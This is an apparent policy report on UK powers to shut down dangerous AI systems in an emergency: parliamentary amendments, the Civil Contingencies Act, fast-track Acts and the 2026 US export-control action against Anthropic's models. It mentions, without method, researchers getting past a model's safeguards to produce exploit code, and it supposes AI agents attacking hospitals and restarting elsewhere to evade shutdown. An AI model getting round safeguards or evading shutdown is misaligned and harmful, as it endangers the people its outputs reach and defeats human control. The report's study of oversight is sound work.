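On 11 September the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Its main reason was that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they remained available or were built elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

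Some people who are very worried about AI agree. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, found the decision understandable. According to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), a switch for one country is not feasible without the cooperation of AI companies and all infrastructure operators. The headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, makes a similar point about systems created in the United States.

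The argument is strong when the model is hosted abroad. British ministers cannot switch off machines in Virginia. If the developer also runs copies of its model in a British data centre to give local users faster answers, ministers could shut those copies down. But the developer's software might then send the criminals' requests abroad, where they would take a fraction of a second longer. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that critics think a shutdown power solves only half the problem, and want British firms to rely less on foreign technology. On 16 June MPs voted by 255 to 77 to reject a clause requiring a government strategy on that reliance (UK Parliament).

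It is also strong for open-weight models. An order could stop copies that officials had found in large British data centres, which would be worth doing if one of them was attacking something. It would not stop someone from downloading another copy and running it on a rented server in another country or a powerful home computer.

If the attack is coming from machines in Britain, disconnecting them stops it, even though the same model also exists in Virginia. The group may start again if it has a second copy abroad, but the hospitals would have gained some time, perhaps several hours, to repair flaws, change passwords and move patients. The government's argument shows that Britain cannot turn off AI in general, but Sobel's clause was about particular buildings and systems in an emergency.

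Ministers would have done better to argue that phone calls, police seizures and national security notices already cover most cases where a shutdown might be needed. These measures do not cover a reluctant building owner who is not a telecoms operator, or an AI agent whose operator has committed no crime. This gap is small, but it could matter a great deal in an emergency.

NC12 would not apply in the pre-release case, because nobody has attacked anything. The government's objection has some merit here too. If Britain blocked the release, the company could launch from another country, and British users might find ways to reach the model.

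### Restricting access instead

Ministers opposed a shutdown power, but in early September they were exploring ways to restrict access to dangerous systems. On 8 September Sobel presented a separate Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban developing superintelligent AI. The government would not support the bill but did not rule out narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

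The planned power over risky suppliers suggests what a restriction might look like. A minister could ban a product or order an organisation to disable or modify it, wherever the supplier was based. The minister would have to consult the organisation and the supplier where practicable, unless doing so would harm national security. Regulations would set out which organisations could receive these orders. In an urgent case, ministers could make those regulations without Parliament's prior approval, but the regulations would normally lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them.

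Ministers can, without contradiction, argue that blocking a model in Britain achieves little and ask for a power to block one, if the aim is to protect the model's users. A hospital that stops using a flawed model is safer whatever the rest of the world does. But the power would not suit the UK-hosted case, because the attackers there are the data centre's customers, not its suppliers.

The AI clause of 19 October did not create a shutdown power either. Smith and Telecompaper describe it as a clause about inspecting and testing AI and learning from incidents. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said nations should agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain could more easily persuade other governments of this if it could show how it would shut down an AI system running on its own soil.

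### A power to stop a release

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that a "power to stop" was missing. This power is wider than Sobel's because it could apply to a model that has not yet harmed anyone. Ministers would need it in the pre-release case.

Another of Lord Clement-Jones's amendments is an example of how Parliament might write such a power. AISI would set safety standards for certain frontier systems and could inspect them. If a system failed to meet the standards, AISI could require the company to suspend or restrict it. AISI could use these powers only if the system's capabilities posed a material risk to the computer systems behind essential services, but it would not have to wait for an attack. A stricter proposal on the House of Lords list would require AISI to approve some AI products before anyone in Britain could use them.

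A power to stop the release of an AI system needs different safeguards from a power to stop an attack. There is usually time before a disputed release to hear the company, consult other experts and allow an appeal. A mistake would cost the company money and delay a useful product. During an attack there may be only minutes to act, and a mistake could disconnect a hospital. If one clause covered both powers, the process might be too slow for an attack or too careless for a release.

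In the United States, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It sets thresholds and gives the power to a named agency, whereas NC12 would leave a minister to judge each emergency. Thresholds help companies work out in advance whether the law applies to them, but they can miss a dangerous model or cover a harmless one. An agency can keep technical staff on call overnight, but it may be better for an elected minister, who must answer for the decision in Parliament, to decide whether to cut off a site that hospitals depend on.

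The American proposal matters to Britain mostly because the leading developers are American. If a model is hosted abroad, a US order could stop it at its source, which no British Act could do by itself. But Britain would depend on US officials to agree that an attack on British companies was serious enough to justify an order.

### What would officials actually switch off?

A data centre may contain thousands of servers used by hundreds of customers. Many customers rent a share of a machine from a cloud company, which may run several customers' software on the same hardware and move it between machines as demand changes. An order to "shut down the AI" could therefore mean several different things.

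| Target | Who carries out the order | Who else loses service | What could keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's account or machines | The hosting company, or the developer of a closed model | Usually nobody, if officials have identified the right customer | The same group's other accounts and servers |
| A model | The developer and any cloud companies that run it | Every lawful user, including people defending networks | Copies of published or stolen weights |
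| A whole site | The data centre operator | Everyone in the building, possibly including hospitals and banks | Copies elsewhere, and services that restart at another site |

Closing the account stops the attack with the least damage to anyone else, so it is the best choice in the UK-hosted case and, if the developer cooperates, in the foreign-hosted case too. It also requires better information than the other options. An internet address might lead officials to the hosting company, but only the company's records can show which customer was using that address at a given time. If the group opened its account with a stolen card and a false name, the company can still close that account but may not know which others belong to the same people.

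Switching off a model makes sense if the model itself is at fault, for example if agents run by many customers begin attacking networks. It would be a very blunt response to one criminal group misusing it.

Shutting the whole site is the last resort. Sobel told MPs that most British data centres are in or around London. In the same debate, Chi Onwurah cited an official estimate that Amazon and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. Another MP said that about 55% of central government organisations had put more than 60% of their systems in the cloud. If officials closed a large cloud site to protect three hospitals, they might take down the systems of ten others, along with a benefits office and a bank's payments.

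NC12 would require the minister to consider how much harm the attack might do, but would not expressly require the minister to compare this with the harm from the shutdown. Any law should require that comparison. The operator should also have to keep an up-to-date list of the essential services on each site, so that the minister can assess the harm a shutdown would do.

### Disconnecting, cutting the power and starting again

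Engineers can stop a server by disconnecting it from the network or by turning off its power. Disconnecting it is usually better, because this cuts the agent off from the hospitals just as quickly and preserves the contents of the machine's memory. Investigators may find the agent's instructions there, or the keys to unlock files it has scrambled. Cutting the power will probably destroy this evidence and may damage other customers' databases.

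Even a complete shutdown may not end the attack. Cloud companies design their systems so that customers' services can keep running after the loss of a building. If the attackers have paid for this service, their agent may restart automatically at a second site when the first one shuts down. The operator would have to suspend the account before closing the site, and might then no longer need to close it.

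An AI service can also depend on companies in several countries. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, notes that a domestic order may affect one part of the chain while the model, the backup or the control software is elsewhere. It recommends layered containment, in which organisations know what AI they use, what it depends on and how to isolate each part. Without this preparation, officials may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling infrastructure that many other services need.

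Restarting can take much longer than stopping, because staff must restore storage and networks before the applications that need them, and check that the attackers have left nothing behind. Businesses have begun to plan for sudden shutdowns. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article by a law firm, treats them as a growing commercial risk after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which cut off British customers without warning.

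### False alarms

Real emergencies would be rare, so even a good warning system could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose British organisations report 2,000 serious AI incidents a year, and one incident a decade is a true catastrophe in the making. If officials wrongly judge one ordinary incident in 1,000 to be catastrophic, they will have two false alarms a year, or about twenty for each real emergency. These figures are invented, but the problem would remain unless officials were almost never wrong.

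Ministers have reason to begin with small steps that they can easily reverse. Disconnecting one customer for an hour on weak evidence might be reasonable, if the company can restore the service and compensate a customer who turns out to be innocent. Closing a site should require much stronger evidence, preferably from more than one source, but NC12 applies the same test to both actions.

Attackers could also try to provoke a needless shutdown, for example by breaking into a server at a hospital's data centre and launching a conspicuous attack from it. If ministers closed the site, they would do more damage than the attackers could have done themselves. Officials would need to find out whether the machines were the source of the attack or another victim, and the hosting company would often be the first to know.

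### Keeping the order itself secure

A switch that could turn off Britain's data centres would be an attractive target for attackers. In the June debate, MPs worried about hidden kill switches in imported technology, and one mentioned hundreds of Chinese-made buses in Norway and Denmark that could have been disabled remotely. Installing equipment in every British data centre that let a minister cut it off remotely would create a similar weakness. An attacker who took over the system could shut down every site in a few seconds, without having to break into each one.

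NC12 requires the equipment needed to comply with an order and a secure way to receive it, but not a remote switch, so staff at the data centre could still carry out the order by hand. This would take a few minutes longer than using a remote switch but would be much safer. Two officials could approve each order, and the operator could call back on a number it already held to confirm the order was real. The government would also need a channel for sending orders that did not depend on the network under attack or on the data centre it was trying to close.

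This check matters more now that a caller can use AI to imitate a minister's voice. Without it, a junior engineer on a night shift might have to decide alone whether to believe an urgent call and disconnect a hospital. Regular drills would give that engineer some practice and show whether the company could find one customer's machines quickly enough to leave everyone else's running. Ministers could ask operators to start those drills now, without waiting for Parliament to agree on a shutdown power.

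## In an emergency, would Britain use emergency regulations or rush an Act through Parliament?

Ministers have no standing shutdown power, but they might be able to create one in an emergency. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary law, called emergency regulations, before Parliament has voted on it. No government has used Part 2. Governments that needed new powers quickly have usually passed an Act through Parliament in a few days, and in 2025 Parliament passed one in a single day to keep a steelworks open.

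On 2 June 2026 Alex Sobel told MPs there was "no big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data centre, according to Westminster Brief's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026). The minister replied about building up Britain's own AI industry and did not address the point. Part 2 would let ministers create a shutdown power within hours if the situation met its tests.

### What counts as an emergency

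The Act's *Part 2 Emergency powers* defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK or one of its regions. War or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security also counts. Damage to human welfare means only loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption of health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The event can happen abroad.

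The list describes consequences, so it can cover harm caused by AI agents even though Parliament wrote it long before they existed. An agent that stops ambulances from reaching patients counts just as a flood would. But the list doesn't include economic loss, so a cyberattack that halted a carmaker for weeks, as one did to Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, would be hard to fit in. Ministers can add the disruption of a particular service to the list if both Houses approve. Adding cloud computing now would settle one legal argument before an attack.

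### Who makes the regulations, and what they can do

Ministers must meet three conditions to make emergency regulations. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. New rules must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it. The need for those rules must be urgent.

New rules count as necessary if relying on an existing law would risk serious delay, if ministers cannot find out in time whether they can rely on it, or if it might not be effective enough. This helps the government a good deal, because ministers do not have to prove that existing law is useless and can cite genuine doubt about an existing power as a reason for making a new one.

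The King normally makes the regulations by Order in Council, on ministers' advice. If waiting for an Order might cause serious damage, the Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or a Treasury commissioner can make them alone. Whoever makes them must state what the emergency is and declare that the regulations meet the legal tests, including compatibility with human rights.

Emergency regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can. They can let officials requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. They can prohibit activities, suspend or change other laws, and let a minister give orders by word of mouth. They can also create offences of disobeying the rules or obstructing the people who carry them out. The limits are mostly on punishment and time:

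- Each provision must be appropriate and in proportion to the part of the emergency it deals with.
- The maximum prison sentence is three months, and only magistrates, or sheriffs in Scotland, can try the offences.
- Fines cannot exceed level 5 on the standard scale, which is £5,000 in Scotland but has had no fixed ceiling in England and Wales since 2015.
- The regulations cannot impose military service, ban strikes, change criminal procedure, or amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 itself.
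- Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and Parliament can amend them.
- They expire after 30 days at most. Ministers can then make new ones, but must meet all the tests again.

If either House is away for more than five days when ministers make the regulations, it must return early.

### The UK-hosted case

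An AI agent that was disabling hospital systems from a British data centre would easily meet the first condition if the damage were serious. An attack on a single clinic probably would not be enough. Even a large attack need not lead to emergency regulations. The government made none in 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England.

The need is plainly urgent while hospitals are losing their systems. Necessity is harder to show, because a police seizure or a national security notice may be enough. But if the building's owner refuses to act and nobody can quickly establish whether either power applies, new rules count as necessary under the Act, because ministers cannot wait for an answer while more hospitals fail. Part 2 therefore fills much of the gap that Sobel's amendment was meant to close.

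The regulations could be short. They might let a minister order the owner to disconnect particular machines and hand over the customer's records, and protect the owner from being sued for obeying. They might also let officials enter the site and do this themselves, which would matter more than penalties if the owner still refused. An order to disconnect one customer would be much easier to defend as proportionate than an order to close the site. If the regulations lapsed a week later, anything officials had done under them would remain valid.

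Some of the Act's requirements suit floods better than emergencies involving computers. The regulations must specify the regions they cover and provide for a coordinator in each one, even if the only task is to unplug a few servers in one town. If they cover Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, ministers must first consult the devolved authorities there, but can skip this when time is short. Lawyers would also have to draft the text during the attack unless they had prepared it beforehand.

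Part 2 would be less useful if the AI were hosted abroad. An attack launched from Virginia could count as an emergency, and ministers could order British network companies to block the service. But the regulations apply only in the parts of the UK they name, so they would not give officials control of the machines in Virginia.

### The pre-release case

The definition of an emergency includes a "situation" that "may cause" one of the listed harms, so it can cover cases where nobody has yet been hurt. If testers warn that a model is unsafe a few days before its launch, government lawyers could argue that the emergency is already occurring and ministers do not have to predict one.

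This argument reads the Act too broadly. The situation must threaten serious damage, but here the damage would occur only if the company released the model, someone tried to misuse it, and both the safeguards and the target's defences failed. Each step is plausible, but together they might take months or never happen. If a distant possibility were enough, almost any hazardous factory would count as a permanent emergency, and the words "about to occur" would have little effect.

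Those words have no fixed time limit. How well they fit depends on what ministers know:

| What ministers know | Is an emergency about to occur? | Is the need for rules urgent? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI warns that AI may one day outpace human control | No | No |
| Tests show that a model can break into hardened networks; launch is six weeks away | Very hard to show | Probably not, since Parliament has time to act |
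| The same model launches tomorrow, as a closed service | Doubtful, because the company can still withdraw it | Arguable |
| The company will publish the weights tomorrow, and a known group plans to use them against hospitals | The strongest case | Yes |

Ministers can prevent copying of the weights only before publication, even if the first attack is a month away. They could therefore urgently need to act without being able to meet the first condition by showing that an emergency is about to occur. Intelligence about a particular group would help them show this, but test results alone might not.

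The company would also point out that ministers did not treat the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra as an emergency, despite its "Critical" rating. Ministers would have to explain why the next model was different, perhaps because it had weaker safeguards or could cause physical harm.

Even a successful ban would expire within 30 days. Ministers could renew it, but each time they would have to declare again that an emergency was occurring or about to occur. Their claim would be less believable by the third month if nothing had happened. Emergency regulations could delay a release while Parliament debated a bill, but they are a poor way to regulate a model whose risks may last for years.

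### Why no government has used Part 2

The Cabinet Office gives the official explanation in its *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), which asked the public for views between July and October. It describes emergency regulations as a last resort and says planners should not assume they will be available. Governments usually prefer laws written for a particular sector, such as energy or water, because Parliament has already examined them and the people who must apply or obey them know what they contain.

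During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers imposed the lockdown in England mainly through regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and asked Parliament for a separate Coronavirus Act. They did not use Part 2, although the pandemic seemed to be the kind of crisis it was for. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the Commons, told MPs in March 2020 that the government had known about the problem too early for the 2004 Act to apply.

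That reasoning is questionable, because the Act does not require an emergency to be a surprise, but it should still worry anyone relying on Part 2 for AI. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that Britain must prepare for serious incidents in which AI systems act beyond their instructions. If one happened a year later, opponents could reasonably ask why ministers had not used the year to pass a law.

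Mason (2026), in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, writes that officials still disagree about why the government did not use Part 2 during the pandemic. He also cites the legal scholar Clive Walker's explanation that politicians dislike admitting a crisis may be beyond their control and are reluctant to accept the scrutiny that comes with the powers. This seems likely to apply to AI too. A minister who declared an AI emergency would alarm the public and might unsettle the markets, while an order under an ordinary cyber security law would attract less attention.

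The Covid-19 Inquiry has since recommended considering Part 2 as a stopgap until Parliament can pass a specific law with better safeguards. The UK government agreed to examine this for pandemics and other crises that affect the whole country, and to review its guidance. It might also adjust the tests and time limits. It is due to report the results to Parliament by March 2027.

Ministers have shown less doubt about the Act's adequacy for cyberattacks. When an MP asked in October 2025 whether it was adequate, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis cited a 2022 review that found it still met its objectives, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025).

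Mason argues that Part 2 would be inadequate in a war against a major power because the government could not use it to conscript people, ban strikes, intern people or set long sentences for sabotage. Most of these limits would hardly matter in the UK-hosted case, where officials need to disconnect machines. But the three-month limit on prison sentences would do little to deter someone who deliberately helps a hostile state keep an AI attack running. Prosecutors would have to rely on the longer sentences in ordinary computer misuse and national security law.

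### Three Acts that Parliament passed in days

Parliament can pass a law very quickly when the government has a majority and most members accept that waiting would be worse. It passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 to let the government nationalise Northern Rock, a mortgage bank whose customers had queued to withdraw their savings. The Coronavirus Act 2020 covered dozens of subjects, from registering retired doctors to delaying elections. LexBlog describes the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 as the first intervention of its kind in an industry since Northern Rock.

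| | Banking, 2008 | Coronavirus, 2020 | Steel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Four days from announcement | Six days from introduction | One day from announcement |
| Main powers | Transfer a bank's shares or business to the state or another company | Detain people who might be infectious; restrict gatherings; postpone elections | Direct how a steel company uses its plant, or take control of the plant |
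| Expiry | One year for new transfers | Two years for most powers, with a Commons vote every six months | None |
| Later criticism | Shareholders received nothing for their shares | Police and prosecutors misapplied it | Parliament has too little say over how ministers use it |

Northern Rock's shareholders objected because the law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support. On that assumption, their shares were worthless. State control of an AI company would cause a similar dispute, since the company's value might depend on a model that the government had just declared too dangerous to sell.

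The problems with the Coronavirus Act support the Cabinet Office's preference for familiar laws. In its first review, the Crown Prosecution Service found that police and prosecutors had wrongly charged people in all 44 cases brought under the Act. The power covered people who might be infectious, and there was no evidence that any of those charged were. The Act was long, and officers were using it only weeks after it passed. Engineers and police would have the same difficulty applying an AI law that Parliament had passed the night before.

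The power to transfer banks expired after a year, so the government had to design a permanent system, which Parliament passed as the Banking Act 2009. The steel Act had no such deadline, and ministers kept using it for 15 months.

### How ministers took control of British Steel

In April 2025 British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, planned to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe immediately. On Friday 11 April the government announced that it would recall Parliament. Both Houses passed a bill the next day, and it came into force that evening.

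The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025) is a useful model for AI because it lets ministers control a company's assets without buying the company. Under section 2, a minister can direct a steel company in England to use particular assets in a specified way. The power applies when it "appears" to the minister that the company has stopped using those assets or might do so, and the minister considers that keeping them in use is in the public interest.

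The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* lets the minister step in if the company disobeys, or there is a risk that it will. The minister may then do anything the company could do to keep the assets in continued and safe use, which could include ordering coal, paying suppliers and giving instructions to staff. Disobeying a direction is a crime, and ministers can also ask the High Court for an injunction.

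Gareth Davies, the most senior official at the business department, agreed with the decision but could not vouch for its feasibility or value for money in the time available, according to Civil Service World's *British Steel*. Ministers therefore had to instruct him formally to proceed. By early 2026 the government had provided about £370 million for raw materials, wages and other running costs, according to a UK Parliament written answer.

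The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* criticises the Act's directions as "disguised legislation". A direction can bind a company much as a new law would, but Parliament does not vote on it. MPs and peers passed the bill without amendment, which suggests a one-day debate leaves little chance to correct the drafting.

### What an AI version would say

A steel furnace is worth saving because it is hard to restart, so the 2025 Act is about keeping things running. An AI Act would more often be about stopping them. Its main provisions might read roughly as follows:

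1. It applies to any company that trains or runs frontier AI in the UK, and to the data centres it uses.
2. The minister may act if there are reasonable grounds to believe that a model, or the machines running it, poses an imminent risk of serious harm, and that other powers would be too slow or too weak.
3. The minister may direct the company to pause training, withhold a release, disconnect machines, secure the weights or preserve evidence.
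4. If the company fails to comply, or is about to move the assets out of reach, the minister may do anything that the company could do to make them safe.
5. Staff in the UK must provide the passwords, keys and technical help that officials need.
6. The company may appeal quickly to a court, and may claim compensation if the minister acted without good reason.
7. Each direction ends after 30 days unless the minister renews it with published reasons, and the whole Act expires after a year.

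The second provision sets a higher standard than the steel Act's "appears" test, because a mistake could cut off hospitals or end a company's most valuable project. It also covers a risk that has not yet caused damage, so ministers could use it in the pre-release case without having to argue that an emergency is "about to occur", though they would still have to show that the danger was imminent. Parliament could choose a lower standard for a short delay than for a takeover of the machines.

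The fourth and fifth provisions would be the hardest to make work. Officials who entered the Scunthorpe site could see the furnaces, and the workers there knew how to run them. Officials who entered an AI developer's London office might find only laptops connected to servers in another country, and head office could cut off the British staff's access within minutes. Unless the weights and machines are in Britain, control of the site might give ministers only some useful documents and the office lease.

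An AI developer's assets are also much easier to move. Jingye could not have taken a blast furnace to China between the government's announcement on Friday and the vote on Saturday, but a developer could copy its model weights to a foreign server in that time, perhaps lawfully. The government might therefore need to freeze the assets temporarily while Parliament debated a one-day AI bill. It could do so through emergency regulations if the case met the legal tests for making them, and this would be a better use of those powers than improvising a month of AI regulation.

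### When would the state need to own the company?

Taking control of British Steel did not settle its future, so ministers later sought ownership. They introduced a nationalisation bill with a public interest test on 14 May 2026, according to the UK Government's *Bill that could nationalise British Steel takes first step through Parliament*. The bill became law on 15 July. BSS's *UK govt announces nationalisation of British Steel* (2026) reports that the government announced the next day that it had taken the company into public ownership.

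Two months gave MPs time to examine the bill in detail. One amendment would have turned the public interest test into a closed list, and another would have made ministers explain themselves to both Houses before taking over a company, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). MPs voted by 251 to 145 against requiring a statement on the liabilities the state might inherit, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* records. Such liabilities would be serious if the state took over an AI developer, because it could face claims from everyone the developer's model had harmed.

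Public ownership would rarely help in an AI emergency. The state does not need to own a server to disconnect it, and buying a leading American developer is beyond Britain's legal powers and probably its budget. Ownership makes more sense if a British AI or data centre company is about to collapse while hospitals depend on it. As at Scunthorpe, the aim would be to keep an essential service running safely until someone else could take it over.

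### A draft bill, or powers in advance?

Ministers who do not want to put a shutdown power into law could keep a draft bill ready instead. Mason suggests something similar for war. Officials would list the powers they might need, work out which the 2004 Act already allows, and put as many of the others as possible into ordinary legislation. The rest would go into a draft Emergency War Powers Bill that Parliament could examine as a crisis approached.

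A draft AI bill would avoid giving ministers wide powers that they might never need. Officials could update it as the technology changed. If ministers published it, developers and civil liberties groups could find mistakes that nobody would notice in a one-day debate. A secret draft would save some time, but these groups couldn't check it.

However, a draft bill cannot require data centres to prepare or hold drills. Britain's experience in 1939 shows why practice matters. The government had detailed plans for moving to war, known as the War Book, and assumed that officials could follow them without having worked with them before. Ronald Wells, a civil servant involved, later wrote that this assumption had proved false.

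Passing a draft bill would also take too long for some attacks. Even the steel Act, one of the fastest in modern times, took longer from the government's announcement to Royal Assent than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's test network. Recalling MPs and peers would be harder if the attack had disrupted trains or phone networks.

Powers enacted in advance solve these problems but create others. Ministers may be tempted to use them in cases that Parliament never considered, and a definition written in 2026 could fail to cover systems built in 2028. Legislating before an attack also does not guarantee better scrutiny, as the hurried AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill shows.

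The better choice depends on how much time each decision allows. A power to disconnect machines during an attack should be in law beforehand, along with the duty to prepare for it, because there may be no time for a vote and the power is narrow enough for Parliament to define now. A power to take over an AI company is much wider, and ministers would rarely need it within hours, so a published draft is more suitable. If Parliament passed that draft in a day, it should insist on an early expiry date. The Covid-19 Inquiry suggested that emergency regulations that take effect before Parliament approves them should expire after about two months, and that ministers should report every two months on how they have used their powers.

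## What happened when the United States government intervened in 2026?

No British government has used emergency powers against an AI developer, but in 2026 the US government acted against one and pressured another. In June it announced a voluntary scheme for examining new models before release, forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back. Since March it had been removing Anthropic's models from the Pentagon's systems, after a dispute over how the armed forces could use them. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so officials relied on export and procurement laws, much as British ministers would have to rely on laws about telecoms or takeovers.

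### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, an instruction to federal departments titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The head of the National Security Agency, which runs America's electronic spying, would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

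Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company could ask whether a model still in development would be covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and agree with officials which "trusted partners" should receive it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait considerably longer. Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days. The law firm A&O Shearman describes the cut as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

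The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. The president probably could not have created one by executive order anyway, because that would have required a power in an existing Act or a new law from Congress, as the legal publication Just Security pointed out. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had little appetite for regulating AI companies, but that looked much less certain ten days later.

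### How a letter took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws. At 5.21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees.

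The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Under American export law, giving a foreigner controlled technology can count as an export even if it happens inside the United States. The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that particular exports need a licence by sending what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, but never one as broad as this.

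Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

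Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some members think it lacks that power now. A rule about particular countries is also an odd basis for restricting all foreigners.

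A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The case was still pending on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). One cabinet member could therefore withdraw a product from the world market without consulting anyone else.

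### How strong was the evidence?

Lutnick's letter said the danger was that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

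A report by researchers at Amazon triggered the intervention. They had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and with their method the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company repeated the exercise with other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

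If that is right, the order did very little to hinder attackers, because they could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also said that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. The case for caution is that one successful bypass might lead to a worse one, and that without its safeguards the model was better at attacking computers than almost any human expert. British ministers could easily face the same choice, with a worrying report and no time to check whether older models could do the same thing.

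The US government could also have objected earlier, because it and Britain's AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

### What British users lost

British customers lost both models at the same time as everyone else. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work had to return to older models or switch to a competitor. That was probably manageable after three days, but it would have been much harder after a year. Organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their networks lost a defensive tool, even though the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks.

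*UK Seeks Exemption from US Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Downing Street was lobbying the White House for an exemption by 15 June. Two days later, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington's answer was "zero chance". AISI had contributed to the safety testing, but this evidently earned Britain no special treatment.

The first exemptions favoured American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the organisations as US ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Their British employees could use the model again, but British organisations, such as a hospital trust in Leeds, still could not.

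*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) draws a similar lesson for Britain. But a British model would need to be nearly as good as the American ones for customers to switch without losing much.

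### The terms of restoration

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic had restored it to the approved US organisations but was still working with the government on access for other partners, including those abroad.

According to a letter seen by Reuters and described by Sobhan, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed.

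Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company said the classifier stopped the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for official research.

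None of the published terms required Anthropic to check its users' nationality. When the models returned, foreigners could use Fable 5 as they had before 12 June. This suggests that export law gave officials a convenient way to stop the model, and that their real concern was its safeguards. The duty to cooperate also extends beyond the original problem to models that Anthropic has not yet built.

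### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to about 20 companies and told the government who they were. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer.

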